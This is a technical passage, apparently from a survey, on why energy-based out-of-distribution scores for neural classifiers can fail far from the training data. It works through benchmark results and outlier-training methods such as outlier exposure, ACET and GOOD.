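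These figures are for random weights, as in an untrained network. Fuchsgruber and colleagues expect training to make a finite Z even less likely, because cross-entropy rewards a high logit for one class. The argument about the last layer also supports this, because if the output weights sum to zero across classes, the largest logit can never fall below a fixed average, and Z is certain to be infinite.

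### The same sum as evidence

The quantity exp(−E(x)) also has a role in Dirichlet networks (also called evidential networks), which output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The distribution has one positive parameter c_k per class, and its mean gives class k the probability c_k / c_0, where c_0 is the sum of the parameters. The larger c_0 is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean, so c_0 serves as a measure of total evidence and should be small for unfamiliar inputs.

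A common way to keep the parameters positive is to set c_k = exp f_k(x). The mean is then the ordinary softmax, and

c_0 = Σ_k exp f_k(x) = exp(−E(x))

Elflein derived this identity in the thesis mentioned earlier. The 2024 paper *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* goes further. It finds that evidential methods learn in almost the same way as energy-based detectors, and argues that they are better understood as such.

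Dirichlet networks with exponential outputs therefore have the same fault. In the small network, the total evidence is 7.8 at (1, 0) and about 485 million at (10, 0). In some of these methods, evidence represents a count of similar training examples, so the value at (10, 0) would mean that the training data included hundreds of millions of examples like this distant input.

Many versions add 1 to each parameter, so that an input with no evidence gets equal probabilities for all classes. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, builds its evidential networks with c_k = exp(f_k(x)) + 1 and measures uncertainty by the vacuity K/c_0, which equals K / (K + exp(−E(x))). The added 1 helps where the largest slope is negative. At (0, 10), it lowers the small network's confidence from almost 100% to 50%, and the vacuity is almost 1, its maximum. Where the largest slope is positive,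 the added 1 makes no difference far enough out, and at (10, 0) the vacuity is about 4 in a billion.

Elflein's own design, the Energy-Prior Network, also adds the 1. Elflein proves that the network's predictions become uniform far from the data, but the proof assumes that the energy rises there. The justification is that the network, unlike ordinary classifiers, also trains its density directly, with methods that would recover the true density in the ideal limit.

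### Three clusters and the effect of labels

Elflein first studied the failure in two dimensions, where it can be plotted. The training data came from three round clusters with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred at (0, 2), (√3, −1) and (−√3, −1). The classifier had five hidden ReLU layers of 100 units each and quickly reached 100% accuracy with cross-entropy training.

The classifier's confidence was low only near the boundaries between classes, and exp(−E(x)) kept increasing with distance from the clusters. The classifier can separate the clusters by making each logit grow outwards in its own third of the plane, and the loss doesn't require that growth to stop beyond the data. An Energy-Prior Network trained on the same points gave high density only around the clusters.

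Another experiment supports the idea that training on labels is responsible. Elflein and colleagues trained energy-based models to fit the density of the data, then added the cross-entropy loss with different weights. At higher weights, the density the models assigned to an input grew exponentially with the input's norm. With one density-training method, sliced score matching, adding labels improved the AUC-PR on natural unfamiliar inputs by a relative 7% to 51%, depending on the training data, but lowered it by 20% to 41% on non-natural inputs such as noise.

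The effect did not appear in every case. With the two other density-training methods, the change on non-natural inputs ranged from a 16% loss to a 3% gain. Training for density seems to counteract the growth somewhat, depending on the method.

### Images multiplied by 255

The clearest test of the theory uses real images. Elflein trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1. The unfamiliar images came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Elflein tested the classifiers on these images both rescaled and with their original pixel values from 0 to 255. Using the original values moves each rescaled image out along its ray from the origin to α = 255.

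The energy detector in this test was a fine-tuned version, also from Liu and colleagues. After ordinary training, it had ten more epochs of training with a penalty for energies above −23 on clothing and below −5 on unfamiliar examples, for which Elflein used uniform noise. With familiar images as the positive class, the thesis reports an AUC-PR of 100.0% on rescaled KMNIST images and 30.69% on KMNIST images without rescaling, the latter with a standard deviation of 0.0 over five training runs.

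The 100.0% may belong to a different test set, because the table's columns seem to be out of order. As printed, the detector fine-tuned to flag noise did worse on noise than on handwriting. If the columns were in alphabetical order, noise would have the 100.0% and rescaled KMNIST the 88.8%. The 30.69% is in the last column either way, and the drop is still very large.

A completely reversed ranking of two equally large sets gives that figure. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) shows that if a share π of the inputs is positive, precision at recall r is at least rπ / (1 − π + rπ). With π = 1/2 this is r / (1 + r), and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.3069. The standard test sets of Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST meet the equal-size condition, with 10,000 images each. Nearly every unrescaled character therefore had a lower energy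 than nearly every picture of clothing.

Even modest slopes can cause a reversal this complete. Fine-tuning pushes the energy of familiar images towards −23 or lower. At α = 255, a largest slope of 0.09 is enough to reach −23 if the offsets are negligible.

The thesis gives results for other methods on the same unrescaled images:

| Method | Score used | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, fine-tuned on noise | energy | 30.7% |
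| Classifier fine-tuned to be unconfident on noise | softmax confidence | 32.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | softmax confidence | 33.7% |
| Dropout (random units switched off at test time) | variance of predictions | 57.1% |
| Dirichlet network trained on noise | spread of the Dirichlet distribution | 71.1% |
| Joint energy-based model, trained for density as well | energy | 95.1% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | variance of predictions | 98.0% |
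| Posterior Network, with a density fitted to internal features | softmax-like confidence | 100.0% |
| Energy-Prior Network, both versions | energy | 100.0% |

The two confidence scores are almost as bad as the energy. We would expect their small advantage if confidence saturates near 100% for both kinds of image, leaving a few pairs in the right order. The joint energy-based model computes its score with the same formula as the first row, so the formula alone does not cause the failure, and training for density can prevent it.

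A method can do well here and still be a poor detector in general. On the five other unfamiliar sets, where chance would give about 50%, the ensemble scored between 49% and 65%, and the joint energy-based model scored between 45% and 79%.

Elflein and colleagues also tested the energy of ordinary classifiers without fine-tuning. On unrescaled images, the AUC-PR was 30.74% for Fashion-MNIST and 30.69% for CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. If they had used the full test sets, with 26,032 images for SVHN and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, a complete reversal of the ranking would have given 15.4%. They presumably used equal numbers of images, in which case the ranking was again completely reversed.

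Fine-tuning on noise seems to have helped more on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Elflein reports 93.4% for the fine-tuned energy on the unrescaled house numbers, or 76.8% if that table's columns are also actually in alphabetical order. If they are, one version of the Energy-Prior Network scored only 30.7% with its energy, so training for density would not guarantee a good score either.

### Noise in graph data

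Fuchsgruber and colleagues found a similar failure in graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as research papers joined by citations. Each item has its own features, usually a record of which words it contains. They replaced the features of some items with standard normal noise, which lies far from such word data, and measured how well the plain energy score detected the altered items. For comparison, they also tested the score on items from classes left out of training.

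| Dataset | AUROC, left-out classes | AUROC, normal noise | AUROC of prediction entropy, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 89.9% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Amazon Photo | 75.2% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Coauthor-CS | 89.9% | 28.8% | 34.7% |

The score in the last column is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. On noise, every result is below the 50% expected by chance, and the energy does slightly worse than the entropy on every dataset. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of altered to unaltered items, so an imbalance between them cannot explain the low values.

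## The case that energy scores work on the inputs that occur

One can accept the derivation above and still use the energy score, because the derivation guarantees failure only at some large, unspecified distance from the training data, and camera images normally have pixel values within the usual range. Most unfamiliar inputs to an image classifier are probably ordinary photographs of things missing from its training data. These photographs usually produce smaller logits than familiar ones, so their energy is higher and the detector ranks them correctly.

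### The original results

Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and computed both softmax confidence and energy from the same logits, so only the scoring formula differed. The unfamiliar images came from six sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures and four collections of scenes. With each score's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images on average, while energy accepted 33.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%. These results do not include the fine-tuning on outliers that the same paper proposed.

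The earlier pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, fits the general pattern. Across all of SVHN, the share of images accepted fell from 48.5% with confidence scores to 35.6% with energy scores.

Average AUROC, which covers every threshold, improved less, from 90.9% to 91.9%. It fell on SVHN and on textures, where it went from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score accepted fewer textures than confidence did at the 95% threshold, so it must have accepted more at some stricter thresholds. Even in the experiment that established the score, then, some textures had energies well inside the familiar range.

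### The score in recent benchmarks

The energy has since lost its clear lead over confidence. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both on a ResNet-50, another convolutional network with skip connections, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, energy | FPR95, confidence | AUROC, energy | AUROC, confidence |
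|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (classes similar to the known ones) | 76.5% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| NINCO (other classes, checked by hand) | 60.6% | 54.1% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Textures | 45.8% | 50.6% | 88.7% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 38.1% | 37.4% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 31.3% | 29.6% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Average | 50.5% | 49.1% | 84.0% | 84.6% |

The figures for SSB-hard probably make both scores look worse than they are. This set comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Set Recognition*. They searched a larger ImageNet collection for classes close to the training classes in ImageNet's tree of categories. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports that an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found that over 40% of these splits overlaps with the training classes, and a detector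 is right to accept the overlapping images. If 40% of SSB-hard shows known classes, and the energy score accepts those images as often as other images of known classes, it accepts about 64% of the rest. That is still a poor result, close to its 61% on NINCO, whose makers inspected every image.

On CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues report that the energy score accepted 48.3% of unfamiliar images, while confidence accepted only 37.2%. On house numbers, the energy score accepted 35.2%, close to the 35.6% reported in 2020, but confidence accepted 25.8%, compared with 48.5% in 2020. The two experiments used different networks, so the energy score's large gain in 2020 seems due in good part to how badly confidence did on one WideResNet.

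The energy does much worse than confidence on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can serve as a classifier if the logits measure how similar an image is to the name of each class. In a test with ImageNet's classes as the known ones, the energy accepted 77.4% of unfamiliar images (plants, textures and varied photographs), while confidence accepted 43.7%. The energy probably does worse because it mainly follows the largest logit, which fell only from an average of 30.8 on known images to 28.7 on textures. Confidence responds to the gap between the largest logit and the others, which shrank by 3.7 because the average of the other logits also rose, from 17.3 to 18.9. Runaway growth of the logits cannot be the reason, because similarities have a fixed maximum.

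Other tests are more favorable to the energy score. *Open Horizons* (2025) found it the most consistent score across three networks. It had the highest AUROC on a ResNet-50 (64.6%) and a ConvNeXt-Tiny (70.6%), and the second highest on CLIP (87.5%). *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) built a harder benchmark from images in ImageNet's validation set and tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The energy score accepted between 67.2% and 88.9% of the unfamiliar images, but no detector accepted fewer than 64.4% on any classifier. On one of the eight classifiers, the energy score's 69.9% was the lowest rate of all 21 detectors.

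For this view, how energy compares with other scores matters less than whether it ranks inputs in the right direction. The lowest energy AUROC quoted here for natural images is 64.6%, which is above the 50% expected by chance. The score is often weak on photographs, but it still ranks them in the right direction, unlike the noisy graph data and the unrescaled images of the previous section.

The energy score at temperature 1 also has nothing to fit, so its results can't be inflated by fitting to the unfamiliar dataset it is tested on. Benchmark tables tend not to show this advantage. Many competing detectors have constants or weights that researchers fit on examples of unfamiliar data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of the resulting gain survives on a dataset left out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, they compared a linear detector fitted on the network's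 features with a score that has no fitted constants. The linear detector's AUROC was 13.7 points higher when the fitting and test images came from the same unfamiliar dataset, but 6.1 points lower when the test dataset was new.

### Why unfamiliar images produce smaller logits

Liang, Hou and colleagues also measured the logits themselves. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they report these averages:

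| Images | Largest logit | Mean of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.19 | 0.57 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | 5.51 | 0.84 |

The earlier bounds on the energy in terms of the largest logit also hold for averages. The average energy is therefore at most −9.02 for the CIFAR-10 images and at least −7.81 for the house numbers. For CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like the training classes, the average energy lies between −9.99 and −7.69, so the bounds don't show whether it is higher or lower than the CIFAR-10 average.

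To see where these differences come from, write h for the output of the last hidden layer and w_k for the weights of class k. If the last layer has no offsets, the logit is

f_k(x) = ⟨w_k, h⟩ = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k

where |h| is the length, or norm, of h and θ_k is the angle between h and w_k. A short h makes every logit small.

Vaze and colleagues tracked the norm while training a small convolutional network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four held out as unfamiliar. The average norm was similar for both groups at the start, but it grew substantially more for the six known classes as training went on.

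They explain this through the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying h by a factor t multiplies all the logits by t. At t = 1, the rate at which the loss changes with t is

Σ_k p_k f_k − f_c

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k and c is the correct class. Take logits of (5, 0, 0), which give the first class a probability of 98.7%. If that class is correct, the rate is 4.93 − 5 = −0.07, so a longer h lowers the loss slightly. If the second class is correct, the rate is 4.93 − 0 = 4.93, and a shorter h lowers the loss a great deal. Training thus lengthens h on images that the network classifies easily and shortens it on those that it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues expect the network to treat images of new classes like uncertain training images, and so to give them a short h. This is plausible, but it remains an analogy, because no training step ever involves the new classes.

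Their detection results support this. The norm alone worked "remarkably well" as a score, and the largest logit beat softmax confidence on all six standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 93.6%. The energy follows the largest logit closely, so it should do about as well. They also found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting new classes, with a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC across methods and datasets. If that holds generally, ordinary progress in classification will also improve detection. The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, where they compared many architectures. It was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

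Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer named this idea the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. It holds that deep networks detect new classes by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of novel ones. For example, a network trained on cats and trucks has learned features for things like fur and wheels. A photograph of a jellyfish activates few of these features, so the logits are small, even though no part of the network represents that jellyfish are new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) classifies softmax confidence as a familiarity-based score, and the energy score is one too.

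The hypothesis also predicts that such scores will be weak on new classes that share many features with the training classes. A wolf has most of the features of a dog, so a network trained only on dogs will detect many familiar features in it. This fits the poor results on SSB-hard and the better ones on plants, and it is one way natural images can cause confident errors.

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the hypothesis but add the attenuation hypothesis. A logit is a weighted sum of the features in h, and for any one class many of the weights are close to zero. Those weights help separate the known classes, but they also suppress features whose unusual values could have revealed a new class. In one example, the researchers compared images of a single ImageNet class with the unfamiliar images that the network assigned to that class most confidently. The average logits were similar, at 8.96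 for the known class and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images. The researchers' own score, which also compares the unweighted features with the average for the class, gave 0.65 and 0.37. This is a severe test because it uses the network's most confident mistakes, and even here the average logit was lower for the unfamiliar images.

The evidence on norms is less consistent than the evidence on logits. PostMax, an earlier method by Cruz and colleagues, relies on the opposite observation, that unfamiliar images have a larger norm than familiar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern and point out that norms differ a lot between classes. Both observations are compatible with the formula for the logit, because an unfamiliar image can have a long h that points away from every w_k. Energy scores only require the largest logit to be smaller for unfamiliar images, so conflicting results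 about the norm do not refute the case for them, although they do count against the norm as the whole explanation.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Benchmarks compare separate collections of images, whereas *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens as inputs gradually become less like the training data. Predictions drift towards the best output for a model that cannot see its input, which Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution. With cross-entropy loss, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% for each class of CIFAR-10. In a regression that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the average label with a large variance.

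They tested three loss functions on images and text. Some of the shifts were synthetic, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 images or blur added to photographs of faces. The natural shifts were sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, skin lesions photographed in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. The classes stayed the same in the classification tests, so this work concerns changes in how things look, while the benchmarks above mostly test new classes.

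Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a dataset was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave that a shifted input was shifted, which is 0.5 if the two datasets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separated. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant solution. For predicted probabilities and for regressions with a variance, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. This distance generally shrank as the datasets became easier to tell from the training data, for both images and text and for all three loss functions.

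The energy can change while the predicted probabilities stay the same, so this alone does not show how the energy behaves. But Kang and colleagues' explanation is relevant. In a trained network, each layer's weight matrix acts strongly on only a few directions. The features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions, and those of shifted inputs less so. Multiplying by the weights therefore gives a smaller result for shifted inputs, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the learned offsets determine most of the output.

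They checked each step on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of the features lay along the strongest directions of the weights. When they replaced the input to one of the last layers with zeros, so that only the offsets remained, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. A ResNet-50 behaved the same way on ImageNet's sketches and renditions.

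They also found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. The drift therefore does not seem to require normalisation layers, which Rocha and colleagues consider part of its cause.

If only the offsets remain, the logits settle near fixed values, and so does the energy. For ten equally frequent classes, the logits must all be close to some common value b, which gives an energy of −b − log 10. The ten CIFAR-10 logits in the table above average about 1 for every set of images. With b = 1, the energy would level off near −3.3. Familiar images average −9.0 or lower, far below that level, so a detector with a sensible threshold would flag such inputs.

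### Direction and distance

At first sight, this seems impossible to square with logits that grow without bound. Yet Kang and colleagues prove their theoretical results for ReLU networks, and their main theorem about shrinking outputs concerns networks without offsets, where growth along a ray is simplest. In these networks f(αx) = αf(x), so the output for any nonzero input is

f(x) = |x| · f(x/|x|)

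that is, the input's length times the network's response to its direction. Kang and colleagues consider only inputs of length 1 or less. They show that in sufficiently deep and wide networks, training leads to weight matrices that are close to rank one, which means that each layer responds strongly to little more than a single direction. Features that miss this direction at any layer lead to a small output. The result is about f(x/|x|), the response to a direction. Hein and colleagues' theorem keeps the direction fixed and lets |x| grow.

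The small network from the earlier sections shows both effects. Suppose the familiar inputs lie near (1, 0), where the logits are 2 and −1 and the energy is −2.05. The point (0.01, −1) has almost the same length but lies in a direction the network barely responds to. Its logits are 0.02 and −0.01, and its energy is −0.70, so a threshold of −1.5 flags it, as defenders of the score would expect. Multiplying this input by 100 gives (1, −100), which has the same logits as (1, 0), so no score based on logits can tell them apart. Multiplying the original input by 255 instead gives an energy of −5.10, so it scores as more familiar than the training data.

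A weak response thus only delays the failure, and the delay may be short. The average largest logit in the table above was 5.51 for house-number images and 9.02 for CIFAR-10 images. In a network without offsets, multiplying the house-number images by 1.64 would make the two averages equal. Real networks have offsets, and image classifiers usually also shift and rescale the pixel values first, so the true factor could be very different. The benchmarks don't measure it, because they replace one set of ordinary images with another and never scale an image far out along its ray.

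The energy depends on whether a change weakens or strengthens the features the network has learned. Rotation, blur and unfamiliar objects mostly weaken them, while scaling an input far enough along a typical ray strengthens them. Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to their rule, and both involve stronger features. The first was a set of adversarial digits, made by changing the pixels slightly in whatever direction increased the loss. These digits produced larger features than normal digits throughout the network, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution.

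The other exception came from a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blur reduced the size of its features, as expected, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, increased it. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An age estimator has no energy score, but impulse noise could also increase the size of a classifier's features while keeping every pixel within the valid range.

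## The case for training on noise and outlier images

Ordinary training does little to lower a classifier's confidence far from its training data, because every training example belongs to one of its classes. One remedy is to add examples that belong to none of the classes and penalise confident predictions on them. The hope is that, with enough of these examples, the network will also be unsure about unfamiliar inputs that were not in its training data. Methods differ in where the extra examples come from and which output they penalise.

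### Uniform predictions on noise

Hein and colleagues followed their theorem with two methods of this kind. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average of −log p(y | x) over training images + λ × average of max_k log p(k | z) over noise images

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the logarithm of the softmax confidence on a noise image z, and it is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With λ = 1, half of each batch consists of noise. Half of the noise images are uniform random pixels, and half are training images with their pixels shuffled. Blurring then smooths the noise images, and rescaling restores the full range from 0 to 1.

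CEDA penalises confidence only at the sampled points. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), penalises the highest confidence in a neighbourhood of each noise image, which contains every image whose pixel values all lie within 0.3 of the original. An exact maximum is out of reach, so 40 steps of gradient ascent look for a bad case at each training step. For testing, Hein and colleagues used a stronger search with 200 steps. They report these mean confidences for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

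| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarially altered noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

The test error hardly changed, at 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. Both methods lowered confidence on plain noise to about 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. But CEDA barely lowered confidence near the noise images, where a search still found inputs that the model classified with almost complete confidence.

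Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training. They made no real difference on CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms. The network seems to learn little about photographs from noise.

### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead. For each outlier z, their method adds the cross-entropy between the predictions and the uniform distribution,

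−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | z)

Like the CEDA term, this loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with the CIFAR images removed. Ten epochs of fine-tuning reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar from 34.9% to 9.5%, and the share of CIFAR-100 images from 62.7% to 38.5%. Both shares were measured with the detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. The test sets were separate from the training outliers, so the gain carried over to new kinds of input.

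Outlier exposure with natural images also reduced false alarms on noise. When every noise value was +1 or −1, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate fell from 47.6% to 0.5%. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead used training images with added noise as the outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Artificial images from a generative network also worked less well than real ones, with a false alarm rate of 37.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.8% after outlier exposure.

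The variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an AUC-PR of 78.5%, counting unfamiliar images as positive. With 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly improved.

### Training the energy itself

CEDA, ACET and outlier exposure all penalise softmax probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not these probabilities, so the penalties constrain the energy only partly.

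In practice, the energy probably rises on outliers too. The average logit stays roughly constant, by the earlier argument about the last layer, so equal logits give a moderate energy, well above that of familiar images.

Liu and colleagues removed this freedom by penalising the energy directly. To the cross-entropy they added, with a weight of 0.1,

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over training images + average of max(0, m_out − E(z))² over outliers

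This is a squared hinge loss, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows quadratically on the other. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. A training image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its margin and gets a penalty of 9. An outlier at −8 is 3 below its margin and also gets a penalty of 9, while an outlier at −4 is above the margin and gets no penalty.

Using the same outlier collection as Hendrycks and colleagues, they compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the six test sets from their original experiments:

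| Score and training | Unfamiliar images accepted, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Confidence, outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy, hinge loss | 3.3% | 47.6% |

The classification error stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's. Each fine-tuned model comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between the two methods are uncertain. The gain over ordinary training is too large to be due to chance.

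With ten classes, meeting the energy margin of −23 requires a largest logit of at least 20.7, whereas the CIFAR-10 image in Liu and colleagues' example had an energy of only −11.19 before fine-tuning. Training therefore pushes logits higher on familiar images. The network may reach these values by making its logits grow faster along the features it has learned, which would worsen overconfidence far from the training data.

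### Farther out

All of these losses act on inputs near the range of valid images, but the overconfidence theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from it. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on networks trained with ACET, measuring the smallest factor by which a noise image must be multiplied to receive 99.9% confidence. They also clipped the scaled images back to pixel values between 0 and 1 and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

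| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The two regions differ most clearly on CIFAR-100, where ACET completely removed the overconfidence on these images inside the valid range but did not change the median factor outside it. On CIFAR-10, ACET pushed the failure more than five times as far out, and on MNIST it pushed it so far that it hardly matters, but no version of the training produced a guarantee.

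A classifier with two hidden units shows why. Let t1 and t2 measure how strongly an image matches the patterns of class 1 and class 2. Both are weighted sums of pixel values, so multiplying the image by α multiplies them by α. The logits are

f1 = 5 ReLU(t1 − 1), f2 = 5 ReLU(t2 − 1)

A typical image of class 1 has t1 = 3 and t2 = 0, which gives logits of 10 and 0 and an energy of −10. A noise image has t1 = 0.2 and t2 = 0.1. Both units are off, so the confidence is 50%, the minimum for two classes, and the gradient of the loss on this image is zero. ACET has nothing to correct either, because small changes to the image leave both units off.

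Multiplying the noise image by 10 raises t1 to 2 and t2 to 1. The logits become 5 and 0, and the confidence is 99.3%. At a factor of 50, the logits are 45 and 20, and the energy is −45, far below that of the real class 1 image. Training cannot just delete the first unit, because the classifier cannot recognise class 1 without it. Training could weaken the response to noise, but halving t1 and t2 would only double the factor needed to produce the same logits, confidence and energy. This kind of change would explain why the factor rose on CIFAR-10 without becoming infinite.

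Training on noise that is already scaled up can, in principle, constrain the slopes. Within one linear region, the difference between two logits is an affine function of the d input numbers. If the difference is zero at d + 1 points in the region that do not all lie in one hyperplane, it is zero throughout the region. For CIFAR-10 images, that takes 3,073 points. But these points cover only one of the many outer regions, and the predictions there would have to be exactly uniform.

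The hinge loss has the same limit, because it has no effect once the sampled outliers are above their margin and does not constrain the energy's slope beyond them. This is consistent with the reversed ranking that Elflein found for fine-tuned energies on unrescaled images. Hein and colleagues recommended CEDA and ACET for better confidence estimates on images, but argued that only a change of architecture can resolve the problem.

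### Certified training over a neighbourhood

ACET relies on a search that can miss the worst case. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 with photographs as outliers and a much smaller neighbourhood, then attacked it with several kinds of search. The AUROC on house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6% when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. In an earlier test with the same limit, ACET's AUROC was still 88.0%. Meinke and colleagues found that the training gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness.

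That earlier test comes from Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their method, GOOD, replaces the search with a provable upper limit. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2u − v, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper bound D_kl on each difference f_k − f_l over the whole neighbourhood, and hence

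confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

GOOD minimises log(1 + D²/2) on each outlier, where D is the largest upper bound on the difference between any two logits in the outlier's neighbourhood. With ten classes, if D is 0.5, the confidence cannot exceed 15.5% anywhere in that neighbourhood. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when the bounds are huge. One variant, GOOD80, applies the bound only to the 80% of outliers where it is easiest to satisfy, because the outlier collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10's classes.

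On CIFAR-100 images, GOOD80 had an AUROC of 85.6%, and no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could lower it below 42.3%. Outlier exposure had a higher AUROC, 92.4%, but attacks reduced it to 11.0%. GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of that design.

GOOD is limited by its design, because its bounds become loose in deep networks. In Meinke and colleagues' comparison, a retrained GOOD80 reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and none of their attempts to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 reached 25% accuracy.

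The training loss is also a likely reason why all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off in the distant regions that Meinke and colleagues examined, which kept its confidence low there. If the upper bound on a unit's input is below zero, the ReLU outputs exactly zero throughout the neighbourhood, and the unit adds nothing to the bounds on the logits. When the whole layer is off, the logits equal the final offsets, which training can make nearly equal. This is an easy way to make the loss on outliers very small.

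But the loss doesn't require the units to stay off as the image moves outward. GOOD bounds the confidence only within 0.01 of each outlier, and a unit that is off there can switch on farther out, as in the two-unit example.

### Recent results with outliers

Later work has mostly tried to improve detection on ordinary images, not to control the slopes. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that uniform targets discard useful information. An unfamiliar school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and a target of equal probabilities trains the network to ignore this. Their method uses the network's own prediction as the target, softened by a temperature that it learns during training. They tested it on OpenOOD v1.5, using softmax confidence as the score. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 classifiers:

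| Training data and test group | Confidence, ordinary | Energy, ordinary | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 91.2% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 79.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 82.5% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 90.9% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

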